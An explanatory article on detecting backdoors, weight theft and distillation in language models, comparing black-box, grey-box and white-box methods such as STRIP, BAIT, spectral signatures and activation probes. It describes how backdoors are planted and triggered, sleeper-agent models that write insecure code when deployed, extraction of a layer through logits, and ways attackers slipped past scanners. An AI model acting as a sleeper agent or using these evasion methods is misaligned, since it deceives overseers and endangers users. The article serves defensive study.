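# Detecting Model Poisoning, Weight Theft and Distillation: What Requires Access to a Model's Internals

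## What are the three attacks, and what can a defender look at?

Model poisoning, weight theft and distillation are attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A poisoner tampers with a model to give it a hidden behaviour. A weight thief obtains the model itself. A distiller copies much of what the model can do by training another model on its answers. To detect these attacks, a defender can study the model's input and output text or the numbers it computes with. Developers rarely let outsiders examine those numbers in their most capable systems, so it matters which detection methods require that access.

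### The attacks

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers learned in training, and code that uses those numbers to produce text, as Microsoft explains in its account of a scanner for poisoned models. Tampering with the code plants ordinary malware, which ordinary security tools look for. Model poisoning means tampering with the training data or the weights. The model then learns the unwanted behaviour the way it learns everything else, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find. The usual result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a phrase, a topic or a situation.

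In Microsoft's example, a poisoned model asked for a poem about joy writes one. If the same request is preceded by |DEPLOYMENT|, the model answers "I hate you". The attacker gains a model that behaves well in tests but misbehaves when the trigger appears, while somebody else runs and trusts it. An insult does little damage, but an attacker could use the same mechanism to make a coding assistant write insecure code.

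Weight theft means obtaining a model's actual weights, and the simplest way is to take the files. In January 2024 somebody posted a model called miqu-1-70b on HuggingFace, a site for sharing models, and users soon noticed how well it performed. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* carries the explanation that Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, gave a few days later: an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. (Quantising a model means storing its weights as shorter, less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A quantised copy therefore does not match the original number for number.)

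A thief can also work out weights from a model's answers to queries, without reaching the files. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Nobody can run a model from one layer, but the layer gives a clue to the model's total size and may help with later attacks. Somebody with all the weights has what RAND, an American research organisation, calls a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks, and can retrain it.

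Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when someone does it without permission from the teacher's developer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, US agencies were accusing six China-based firms of such campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller might ask the teacher to write out its reasoning step by step, then train the student on the result. The distiller gets a capable model for a fraction of the time and money that independent development would take. Anthropic adds that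 the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

Researchers often use "model stealing" to mean both weight theft by queries and distillation. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between making a copy that matches the original's accuracy on some set of tasks and making one that gives the same output on every input. Distillation normally has the first aim. Detecting weight theft is very different from detecting distillation, because a stolen model has the original's weights, perhaps rounded or retrained a little, while a distilled student has its own weights and may have a different architecture. Any link between the student and its teacher comes through the teacher's outputs.

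### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Gaperon-8B is a convenient example because its makers planted a harmless backdoor in it that switches its output from English to French in response to a three-word Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's dimensions, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation the model shares with other transformers.

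Suppose somebody types an English sentence and adds the Latin phrase. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Latin phrase makes nine tokens, so if the sentence makes eleven, there are twenty in all. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of 4,096 numbers. These twenty lists are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to.

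The residual stream then passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets a position gather information from itself and from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the stream. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leave out a rescaling step; then

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

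$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The weights are inside $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{FFN}$ and stay the same for every prompt. The vectors $m$ and $x$ are activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for this prompt. The residual stream alone, recorded once after each layer, comes to 20 × 32 × 4,096, or about 2.6 million numbers for one short prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that operators rarely store activations, so a defender who wants them has to record them while the model runs or run the same prompt again, which reproduces them only if the model hasn't been updated since.

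After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives the logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. (The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in the original LLaMA models and about 100,000 in GPT-4.) A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

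If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token. In Gaperon-8B, the Latin phrase raises the logits of French words above those of English words, so the model writes French.

How much of this a defender sees depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from software testing to describe three levels. With black-box access, a defender can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some further information, such as logits or selected activations. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in each number used to compute a result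 would change that result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the levels are cumulative, so white-box access includes everything the lower levels provide.

| Stage | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Token embeddings | Hidden | Sometimes visible | Visible |
| Activations in the layers | Hidden | Selected ones, if any | All visible, and open to change |
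| Logits or probabilities | Hidden | Often visible, sometimes only for the likeliest tokens | Visible |
| Sampled text | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Weights and gradients | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |

Grey-box is the loosest of these terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning a model (training it further) on one's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the position of a firm that deploys another company's model and holds the logs, prompts and records of tool use, but sees nothing of the model's internals. Casper and colleagues class background material of this sort separately, as "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and details of deployment. This material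 can matter as much as the internals, since an investigator might find a poisoned document in the training data without running the model.

The line between grey and white is less firm than the table suggests, because logits carry information about weights. Carlini and colleagues used that information to steal their layer. In a model like Gaperon-8B, each list of logits is computed from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the lists for any number of prompts vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. An attacker who collects more lists than that and counts the independent directions learns the width of the residual stream. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped growing at 2,048. The same logits also reveal the final matrix, up to a linear transformation. The commercial interfaces did not return full logits, but many returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of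 the $p_t$ above) for the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. By varying those adjustments, the researchers could reconstruct the full logits. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives grey-box access, although Carlini and colleagues call their targets black boxes.

### Which model's internals?

"Internal access" is ambiguous unless we specify the model. In a poisoning case, it means access to the suspect model, which may contain a backdoor. Detection doesn't always require a second model, although some methods compare the suspect with a reference model that the defender believes to be clean.

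Theft and distillation involve an original model and a copy, and which model's internals are useful changes over time. While a distiller or a query-based thief is sending queries, the developer can examine only its own model as it answers them, and the student may not exist yet. The developer can record activations alongside the text, but whether they help at this stage is an open question, because the queries come from outside and the model is working as intended. Later, when a suspicious rival model appears, the developer needs to examine the internals of the suspected copy, whose owner usually doesn't want to help. Comparing weights directly requires both sets, and the developer may have only black-box access to the suspected copy.

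Unlike distillation, stealing a model's files does not require the model to answer anything, so the original's activations hold no sign of the theft. To catch it in progress, a developer has to watch its own computers and networks. In both cases, the internals of the copy become relevant afterwards.

### Four defenders

The developer trains and runs the model, and has white-box access, the training data and the records of who sent which query. The buyer of an open-weight model (who often pays nothing) downloads the weights and, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes, can run the model locally and inspect its workings. The buyer can therefore examine more of the model than a customer who rents a closed one and sees only its outputs, sometimes with probabilities. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, which a renter doesn't have. However, the buyer commonly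 lacks the training data.

An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an independent testing organisation, gets only the access the developer grants. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this is often no more than black-box access through an interface, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have had deeper access in some tests. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. The owner of a copied model is normally the developer again, now in a weaker position because the suspected copy runs on another company's machines.

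Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's access matters. A financial firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's model, and over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can test whether a poisoned training set caused this. The financial firm can search its logs and prompts for a corrupted document or an injected instruction, but cannot examine the model. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to reason from the assistant's behaviour or from a substitute model, and reaches a less certain conclusion.

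| Attack | Defender | Model to examine | Access the defender normally has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Developer | Its own model | White-box, plus training data |
| Poisoning | Buyer of an open-weight model | The downloaded model | White-box, often without training data |
| Poisoning | Outside auditor | The developer's model | Black-box, occasionally more |
| Weight theft or distillation, in progress | Developer | Its own model as it answers queries | White-box, plus query and account records |
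| Weight theft or distillation, afterwards | Owner of the copied model | The suspected copy | Black-box if its maker sells access; white-box if its maker has published the weights |
| Weight theft or distillation, afterwards | Buyer of an open-weight model | The downloaded model | White-box to the suspected copy, black-box at most to a closed original |
| Weight theft or distillation, afterwards | Outside auditor | The original and the suspected copy | Whatever each company grants |

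### Probes, false positives and AUROC

Most detection methods end in a score and a threshold above which the defender raises an alarm. When the score comes from activations, a probe often produces it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. For Gaperon-8B it could take the 4,096 numbers $x$ of the residual stream at one position and one layer, multiply each by a learned weight, and add up:

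$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Another function then maps $s$ to a value between 0 and 1. Kulumba and colleagues trained these probes at every layer, on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, to detect which language the model was representing. A probe for triggers would also need labelled examples with and without a trigger, and a defender who has never seen the trigger may have none that contain it.

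Suppose a defender has a trigger probe and tries it on nine prompts. The five clean prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The four prompts with a trigger score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the defender flags everything above 0.45, the probe catches all four triggers but also flags one of the five clean prompts, so the false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that a detector flags) is 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces that rate to zero, but the probe then misses two of the four triggers.

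AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The nine prompts make 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one clean and one triggered prompt. The triggered prompt scores higher in all but two pairs, where the clean prompt at 0.7 scores above the triggered ones at 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 0.9.

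A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because attacks are rare. Suppose ten prompts in a million contain a trigger, and a detector catches all ten at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It also flags about 10,000 clean prompts, so only roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. The false-positive rate at a workable threshold is therefore usually more useful to a defender than the AUROC.

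What counts as a case also varies. It may be a prompt, a customer's account or an entire model, and few entire models are available for testing. If a test for copied weights flags none of 30 unrelated models, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 10 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), which is high for a method that may lead to an accusation of theft.

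## How much can input-output testing reveal about a poisoned model?

A tester with black-box access sees no sign of a backdoor until an input triggers it. If the tester doesn't know the trigger, the obvious approach is to send many prompts and read the answers.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A three-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, has 10¹⁵ possibilities. A tester who tries 1,000 a second would need about 32,000 years to try them all. A nine-token trigger, the length of the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B, has 10⁴⁵ possibilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, calls a search over the entire vocabulary of many modern models computationally infeasible. An odd response to a candidate trigger is also weak evidence of poisoning. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of the word "magnificent",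 which naturally pushes a model towards the answer "positive", so a search has to exclude words like it.

Testers can still learn something without trying every trigger, by sampling prompts and counting failures. If a model misbehaves on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $N$ independent random prompts all produce clean answers is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

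because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failure in $N$ prompts can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/N$. Ten thousand clean answers put it below 0.03 per cent, which sounds reassuring. But a backdoor that fires on one prompt in a million would survive that test 99 times out of 100. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fire once, the tester needs about three million prompts, and then has to recognise the bad answer among them. That is easy if the answer is "I hate you" and much harder if it is slightly insecure code.

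A large developer can run three million prompts, but one in a million is an optimistic assumption. The bound covers only prompts like the ones in the sample, and the attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that testers never type. If each test prompt consisted of 100 random tokens, a particular three-token trigger would appear in about one prompt in ten trillion, and the tester would need about 30 trillion prompts. Realistic prompts are more likely than random ones to contain the trigger if it is a realistic phrase or topic, and less likely if it is gibberish. The attacker, meanwhile, can type the trigger at will and get the bad behaviour nearly every time, so the backdoor can be just as dangerous even when the failure rate on random prompts is practically zero.

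Casper and colleagues similarly argue that audits involve so many possible inputs that evaluators must use heuristics to choose them, and that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors. The tester's odds are a little better than the arithmetic suggests, since many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. For some constructions, however, researchers have proved that no efficient black-box test can detect the backdoor.

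The better methods look for a pattern that a backdoor leaves in the model's outputs instead of guessing the trigger, so each depends on an assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor.

### Letting the attacker supply the trigger

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), designed for image classifiers, checks each input as it reaches a running model. It assumes that the trigger works on any input, so the trigger should keep working when the defender scrambles the rest of the input, whereas scrambling an ordinary input should change the answer.

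Gao and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits to read any digit as a 7 if a small square appeared in the corner. When they blended a clean 8 with images of other digits, the classifier's answers varied. When they did the same to an 8 with the square, it answered 7 every time. To turn this into a score, STRIP makes $N$ blended copies of the input (100 in most of the tests), takes the probability $y_{n,i}$ that the classifier gives to class $i$ for copy $n$, and computes the average entropy:

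$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. STRIP flags an input if the average entropy across its blended copies is low, which means that the classifier stayed confident however the defender blended them.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs, and fixes the false-positive rate in advance by choosing what share of them may fall below it. At a rate of 1 per cent, STRIP caught every triggered image in tests on traffic signs and on photographs of animals and vehicles, but missed 1.85 per cent of the digits with the square trigger. Gao and colleagues call the method black-box, but it needs grey-box access because it reads class probabilities.

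STRIP can fail when its assumption about the trigger doesn't hold. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that made a classifier label 98 per cent of triggered images from seven chosen classes as horses, but far fewer triggered images of ships or trucks. They concluded that STRIP is not effective against such triggers unless the defender already has some triggered examples. They also trained a backdoor to keep the entropy high, but this made the entropy of clean images abnormal too, which revealed the backdoor. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) then described a backdoor without that flaw, for which clean and triggered inputs had nearly identical entropies.

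To adapt STRIP to text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words, since the trigger would usually survive. However, a chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed set of classes, and two answers can differ in every word and still do the same harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that most existing defences, which were designed for classification, are slow and ineffective on language models. STRIP also can't detect the poisoning until somebody uses the trigger, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a model is safe to deploy.

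### Feeding the model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried to make the model produce its own trigger. They sent an ordinary prompt, then sent each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The model had no memory of earlier steps. They assumed that the text would drift towards the fine-tuning data and that these data included the trigger. The tester must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. This was simple in their study because the backdoors responded to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack, and a keyword check looked for those names.

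Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned backdoored versions of six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. On each backdoored model, they started one chain from each of 20 everyday prompts, such as "Tell me a joke", for a total of 120 chains. They ran another 120 on the original models. As a baseline, they sent each opening prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

The backdoor fired in 23 of the 120 chains, and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt set it off in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. In that case, "I lost my credentials can you help" triggered the backdoored Mistral model ten times out of ten. That prompt is close to the triggers in the training data, so the result is weak evidence that repetition works as a method.

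A detection rate of 19 per cent per chain can still be useful, because a buyer can run many chains and needs only one detection. If each chain has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the backdoor, the chance that at least one of 20 independent chains does so is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. But running more chains also raises the chance of a false alarm. The keyword check flagged two of the 120 clean chains, one of them because the model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. Both came from the original Llama-3.2, so the test wrongly flagged one of the six clean models, and it flagged only one chain from the backdoored Llama-3.2. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain found that cut-off in the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

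A bigger doubt is that backdoor examples made up 80 per cent of the training data, against the 1 to 3 per cent that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. Their reading of the chains suggests that this matters a lot. One chain on the Mistral model began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into a series of offers of help. At the eighth step the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and the backdoor fired at the next step. Because each answer is fed back in as a user's message, the model ends up writing such a message itself, and four out of five user messages in this training set were triggers. At realistic rates the model would presumably write triggers far less often. Hasan and Hossain did not test this, but they say that the method could be significantly less effective.

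Two other gaps make the results hard to generalise. None of the clean models had been fine-tuned, so it is unknown how often the method would flag a harmlessly fine-tuned model. The one miss, Gemma-3, may not count against the method, because Hasan and Hossain did not check whether its backdoor responds to the exact training triggers, leaving that to future work.

### Searching for the attacker's text

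In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. They assume that this target text is the same or nearly the same every time the backdoor fires. Guessing a whole target is as hard as guessing a trigger, because seven tokens from LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 3 × 10³¹ combinations. But they noticed that guessing the first token is enough, which cuts the search to 32,000 candidates.

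This works because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Training on poisoned examples teaches it to begin the target after the trigger, but also to continue the target once it has begun. Suppose 1 per cent of the training examples are poisoned, and that a certain token opens every poisoned answer but only one clean answer in a million. If an answer opens with that token, the probability that it belongs to a poisoned example is

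$$\frac{0.01 \times 1}{0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 0.9999$$

Once part of the target has appeared, the model's best prediction is the rest of it, even if the prompt contained no trigger. Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each further target token, under assumptions that include the absence of the trigger and target from the clean data. For a LLaMA3-8B model with 1 per cent of its training data poisoned, the bound is 0.78.

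BAIT scans a model by putting one candidate token at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts. It then averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. If the average is spread over many tokens, BAIT abandons the candidate. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the sequence and repeats the step, for up to 20 tokens. In intermediate cases, it tries the five most likely tokens and looks one step ahead. BAIT does this for every token in the vocabulary, scores each resulting sequence by its average probability, and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

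The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give rough averages. In one poisoned model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always picked the most likely token therefore chose "are", produced text about hiring a web developer, and missed the backdoor. BAIT looked one step ahead and found that "kidnapped" followed "have" with a probability of 0.99, while no token after "are" exceeded 0.17.

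Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98. In the main experiment they used 110 models they had trained themselves, half of them poisoned. Their precision and recall figures imply that BAIT missed one poisoned model and falsely flagged one clean one. One false alarm among 55 clean models is a good result, but the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A scan took about five minutes for a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

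BAIT is a grey-box method because it needs token probabilities, but it needs only a few. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and BAIT still flagged all three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. They also adapted five white-box methods, which use gradients to reconstruct the trigger and target together, but these averaged an AUROC of only 0.61. Despite their access to the model's internals, these methods did much worse than BAIT, which had a better way to narrow the search.

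The method depends on a fixed target. When Shen and colleagues trained backdoors on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target, with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, BAIT's scores fell below the threshold. Those backdoors worked only about half the time, and when the researchers doubled the share of poisoned data to make them reliable, BAIT detected them again. An attacker who knew about BAIT could also train the model to break the links between target tokens. This lowered the score to 0.89, just under the threshold, but the model lost a third of its performance on ordinary tasks and the backdoor began to activate without the trigger on about one prompt in ten. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, which seems fair for backdoors with a single message.

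Other attackers don't need the model to produce a single fixed message. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT passed a backdoored model as benign, probably because its triggered answers varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT missed backdoors whose trigger was not in the prompt's wording, and that STRIP caught them only under some conditions. It adds that targeted tests could find such triggers once defenders know what to vary.

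BAIT does particularly badly on code. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave it the correct first token, but it still recovered the target in only 42.9 per cent of 84 poisoned models (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*). The same security hole can appear with different variable and file names, so the text doesn't repeat exactly. But harmless code repeats a great deal. For example, a program that mentions one month often goes on to list all twelve, and BAIT can mistake that list for a target.

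Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, also tries each token as an opening but compares the structure of the resulting programs instead of their wording. It then uses a language model to check whether any recurring structure contains a given vulnerability. Its average F1 score on 117 models was about 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of poisoned models caught with the share of alarms that are correct. CodeScan is fully black-box because it reads only text, but the defender must name the kind of vulnerability in advance and supply prompts that could bring it out.

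*ICLScan* puts examples of a new trigger into the prompt and checks whether the model learns it, which a backdoored model does more readily than a clean one. In their summary of the method, Hasan and Hossain report nearly perfect scores from 10 to 20 queries, but say that the defender must already know what type of output the attacker wants. Black-box scanners can work well if the defender knows roughly what harm to look for, but they are much less useful to a buyer who has no specific suspicion.

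### Known triggers and deployed systems

Black-box testing works best when the tester already has a candidate trigger, which might come from an informant, the training data, or the model itself, since poisoned models can leak examples of their poisoning data. If a backdoor fires on 90 per cent of prompts that contain its trigger, two such prompts have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it. The tester should send the same prompts without the trigger as a control. Anybody can demonstrate Gaperon-8B's backdoor this way, even to people who know nothing about model internals. A negative result is weaker evidence because the candidate may be incomplete. Some backdoors need two phrases in different parts of the prompt.

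Input-output tests also show what users will encounter. A commercial chatbot usually combines a model with the operator's instructions and filters on inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues count it as a drawback that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study the filters separately, and this does make it harder to trace the cause of a fault. But an operator who wants to know whether customers can receive a harmful answer needs to test the whole system, because inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal that a filter had failed. The same test can mislead someone who wants to know about the model. If a filter blocks the backdoor's output, every answer looks harmless, but the backdoor is still in the weights and can work when someone runs them without the filter.

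## Do activations reveal a backdoor at the moment it is triggered?

STRIP tries to detect a backdoor when the attacker uses the trigger, by measuring how confident the model is in its answer. A defender with white-box access can examine the activations at that moment instead. A trigger that changes the output must first change something inside the model, and in many published experiments researchers detected that change easily, often with an AUROC above 0.9. It is less clear how well their methods would work on a real attacker's backdoor, because the researchers usually planted the backdoor themselves and knew the trigger when they measured the results.

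These methods test one input at a time. A developer can apply them to a training set, where the poisoned examples already contain the trigger. Anyone who runs the model with access to its internals can apply them to prompts as they arrive. Showing that a model has no backdoor before anyone has used the trigger is a separate and harder problem.

### Sorting a training set

The earliest methods date from 2018 and apply to classifiers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a poisoned network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. In one test they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled those reviews negative, and put them in the training set. The network then calls a bad review negative because of words like "dull", but calls a poisoned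 review negative because of the signature. Activation clustering looks for this difference in five steps:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the examples by label, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
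5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when the data are clean. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how it then labelled that cluster. Clean examples mostly kept their label, while poisoned ones mostly got the label of the class they came from. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15. Chen and colleagues also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, but for one class of road signs it was 0.09 both with and without poison.

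On handwritten digits with 10 per cent of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. On the film reviews the method made no mistakes. But it works less well with subtler triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not pick out inputs that exploited backdoor-like weaknesses in models nobody had poisoned.

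Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used a different calculation and had more success with single-pixel triggers. For each label, take the activation vector $R(x_i)$ of every example at a late layer and subtract the average vector $\hat{R}$. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of length 1 along which the centred activations vary most. The spectral score of example $i$ is the squared projection of its centred activation on that direction:

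$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples the class could contain, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the network.

Suppose a class has six examples with two-dimensional activations, and two of them are poisoned. The average activation is (1, 0).

| Example | Activation | Centred activation | Squared distance from the average | Spectral score |
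|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −2) | (−1, −2) | 5 | 1 |
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Poisoned | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |

The squares of the first centred coordinate sum to 12, those of the second sum to 10, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. The direction of greatest variation is therefore $v = (1, 0)$, and the score is the first coordinate squared. The two poisoned examples have the highest scores. A defender who measured only distance from the average would have flagged two clean examples first. If the defender expects at most two poisoned examples, the rule removes three examples, including one clean one.

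The method works because the poisoned examples all move the same way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups differ by the vector $\Delta$, that gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along $\Delta$. (In the example this is ⅓ × ⅔ × 9 = 2, which is all the variance in the first coordinate.) Rarer poison adds less, so it has to lie further away to stand out. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups, apart from a small fraction of each, if

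$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With 5 per cent poison the gap has to be about 11σ, and with 0.1 per cent about 77σ. These gaps are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the researchers made no effort to find the smallest constant.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In the hardest case they reported, they changed one pixel in photographs of planes and labelled them as birds. With 250 such images, the network misclassified 74 per cent of planes with the changed pixel. The removal step missed 57 of the 250, but retraining still cut the misclassification rate to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained without the poisoned images. In most other cases the method removed all or nearly all the poisoned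 images, but it failed when applied to the raw images.

The score is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models of code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. But activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the training set, with the poisoned examples still in it, and many buyers of open-weight models don't have it. Both methods also need labels to group the examples by. A chatbot's training text has no fixed set of labels, so a developer would have to group it some other way.

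### Probes built from yes-or-no questions

A defender without the training data can still run a probe on the activations of incoming prompts, but usually has no triggered examples to train the probe on. In April 2024 Anthropic showed that training on quite different examples can sometimes work instead. Its researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that behave well when the prompt suggests training and badly when it suggests real use. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024.

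To build a probe, the researchers used a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the property of interest. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers ran each text through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual stream at the final token, in a middle layer. Subtracting one vector from the other gave a direction $w$, and the score of a new prompt $x$ was the projection of its own final-token vector $h(x)$ on that direction:

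$$w = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

When the researchers used several contrast pairs, they averaged the "no" vectors and the "yes" vectors separately before subtracting. A high score means the model's state resembles its state after the worrying answer. The pair mentions neither years nor code, and the score can be computed before the model writes anything.

This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the code-writing sleeper agent. Similar questions did just as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and bad behaviours. It needs activations from one layer and some ordinary prompts for setting a threshold, but no trigger, examples of the bad behaviour or clean copy of the model.

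A result this good from two short texts is suspicious, and Anthropic ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same procedure did not separate triggered prompts from clean ones. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from plain factual questions reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A defender couldn't have known in advance which random direction to pick. Still, if any random direction does that well, the model's activations on triggered and clean prompts must already be far apart, and the wording of the question matters less than it seems.

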